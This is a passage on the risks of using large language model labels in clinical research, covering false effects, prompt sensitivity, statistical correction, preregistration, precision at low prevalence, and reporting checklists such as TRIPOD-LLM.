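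These figures probably overstate the risk for a careful clinical study. Baumann and colleagues counted a conclusion as wrong whenever it differed in statistical significance from the result based on human labels, so a tiny shift across the significance threshold was enough. About half their comparisons used groupings that were not in the original data. These often split texts by a keyword, which might itself affect a model's labels. The tasks were not clinical, and no model was newer than 2025.

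Still, a similar sensitivity appears in the Rett syndrome data. Human reviewers found diarrhoea in 26% of the patient periods they labelled. Palacios and colleagues' published scores imply that the same model's labels would have given a rate of 23%, 28% or 39%, depending on how severe the prompt required diarrhoea to be. They chose the prompt that gave 23%, which is close to the human figure partly because the model's misses and false alarms offset each other.

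Baumann and colleagues also tested ways to reduce false effects. Using 100 human labels alone produced false effects about 10% of the time, compared with 30% to 38% for uncorrected model labels. Design-based supervised learning and a related method also reduced false effects, but they missed many more true effects than uncorrected model labels did. With 1,000 human labels, using those labels alone gave the best balance of errors.

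That seems to conflict with Egami and colleagues' results, where the correction gave more precise estimates from the same number of human labels. But the gains were often small, and estimating the correction adds uncertainty of its own. A team that can afford 1,000 human labels should also calculate the result from those labels alone, and use the corrected version only if its interval is clearly narrower.

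Researchers who choose the prompt and model before seeing any results are not tempted to pick whichever gives the result they want. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) goes further and has researchers commit to a model that has not been released yet. Of seven set-ups that produced a false result on an existing model, six did not produce one on the next model. The sample is small, but a registry could easily adopt the rule.

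### What each use can tolerate

**Group statistics** can tolerate the most labelling error because researchers can correct the statistics using a human-labelled sample. A rate or a comparison can be sound even if thousands of individual labels are wrong.

**Training data for a smaller model** can contain some random errors, which tend to average out over many notes, but consistent errors do not average out. If the large model marks spasticity whenever a note mentions baclofen, the small model will learn to do the same. Testing the small model therefore requires human labels, because a test against the large model's labels would score the copied mistakes as correct.

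**Registry entries** are harder, because other researchers will look up individual patients. The relevant figure is precision, which falls as a finding becomes rarer. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the formula:

precision = recall × true ÷ (recall × true + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true))

At a recall of 0.83 and a specificity of 0.95, 81% of the marked notes are correct when 20% of all notes record a fall, 65% when 10% do, and 25% when 2% do. The statistical corrections give the number of wrong labels but don't identify them. At the 10% rate, a person who checked the 128 marked notes in every 1,000 would remove the 45 false alarms, but 17 missed falls would remain.

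**Decisions about one patient** leave the least room for label errors. Camuffo and colleagues advise against relying on model labels for individual assessments with serious consequences, such as a diagnosis, except as advice under strict human oversight. Clinicians can still use labels to choose which notes to read first, as in the Stanford infection study, provided they read the note before acting. Unmarked notes need a separate safeguard, since the label won't prompt anyone to open them.

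### What a paper should report

Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*, set out a checklist of 19 main items for medical research. These matter most for labelling:

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| 5e | How the team handled missing data, including notes without a usable label |
| 6a | The model's name, version and last date of training |
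| 6c, 7c | The settings, and the date of the run if the model is closed |
| 8a | The codebook, with examples |
| 8b | How many people labelled the notes, what share had more than one reader, and how well the readers agreed |
| 8c | The annotators' background and experience |
| 9a, 9b | How the team designed and chose the prompt, and on which data |
| 19d | The intended use, and how far a person oversees it |

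*Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* applied the checklist to published research on kidney disease and found that studies often omitted details of the data, the model and the prompts. Palacios and colleagues used the checklist to disclose that their reviewers had no written guideline and that they could not report an agreement statistic.

In a companion checklist, *The Minimum Information about CLinical Artificial Intelligence Checklist for Generative Modeling Research*, Miao, Chen and colleagues (2024) ask researchers to report the exact wording and score of every prompt they tried. They also encourage researchers to report performance separately for different groups of patients, which would reveal errors that create false differences between the groups.

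TRIPOD-LLM asks researchers to discuss how a study's limitations might bias its findings, but it does not require a corrected result. A paper that draws conclusions from model labels should give one anyway, beside the uncorrected figure and for each group it compares. For the falls example, two or three sentences are enough:

> The model labelled 12.8% of 100,000 notes as recording a fall. Its recall was 0.83 and its specificity 0.95, measured against blind human labels for 1,000 randomly chosen notes. The rate corrected for these errors was 10.0% (95% confidence interval 8.5% to 11.5%).
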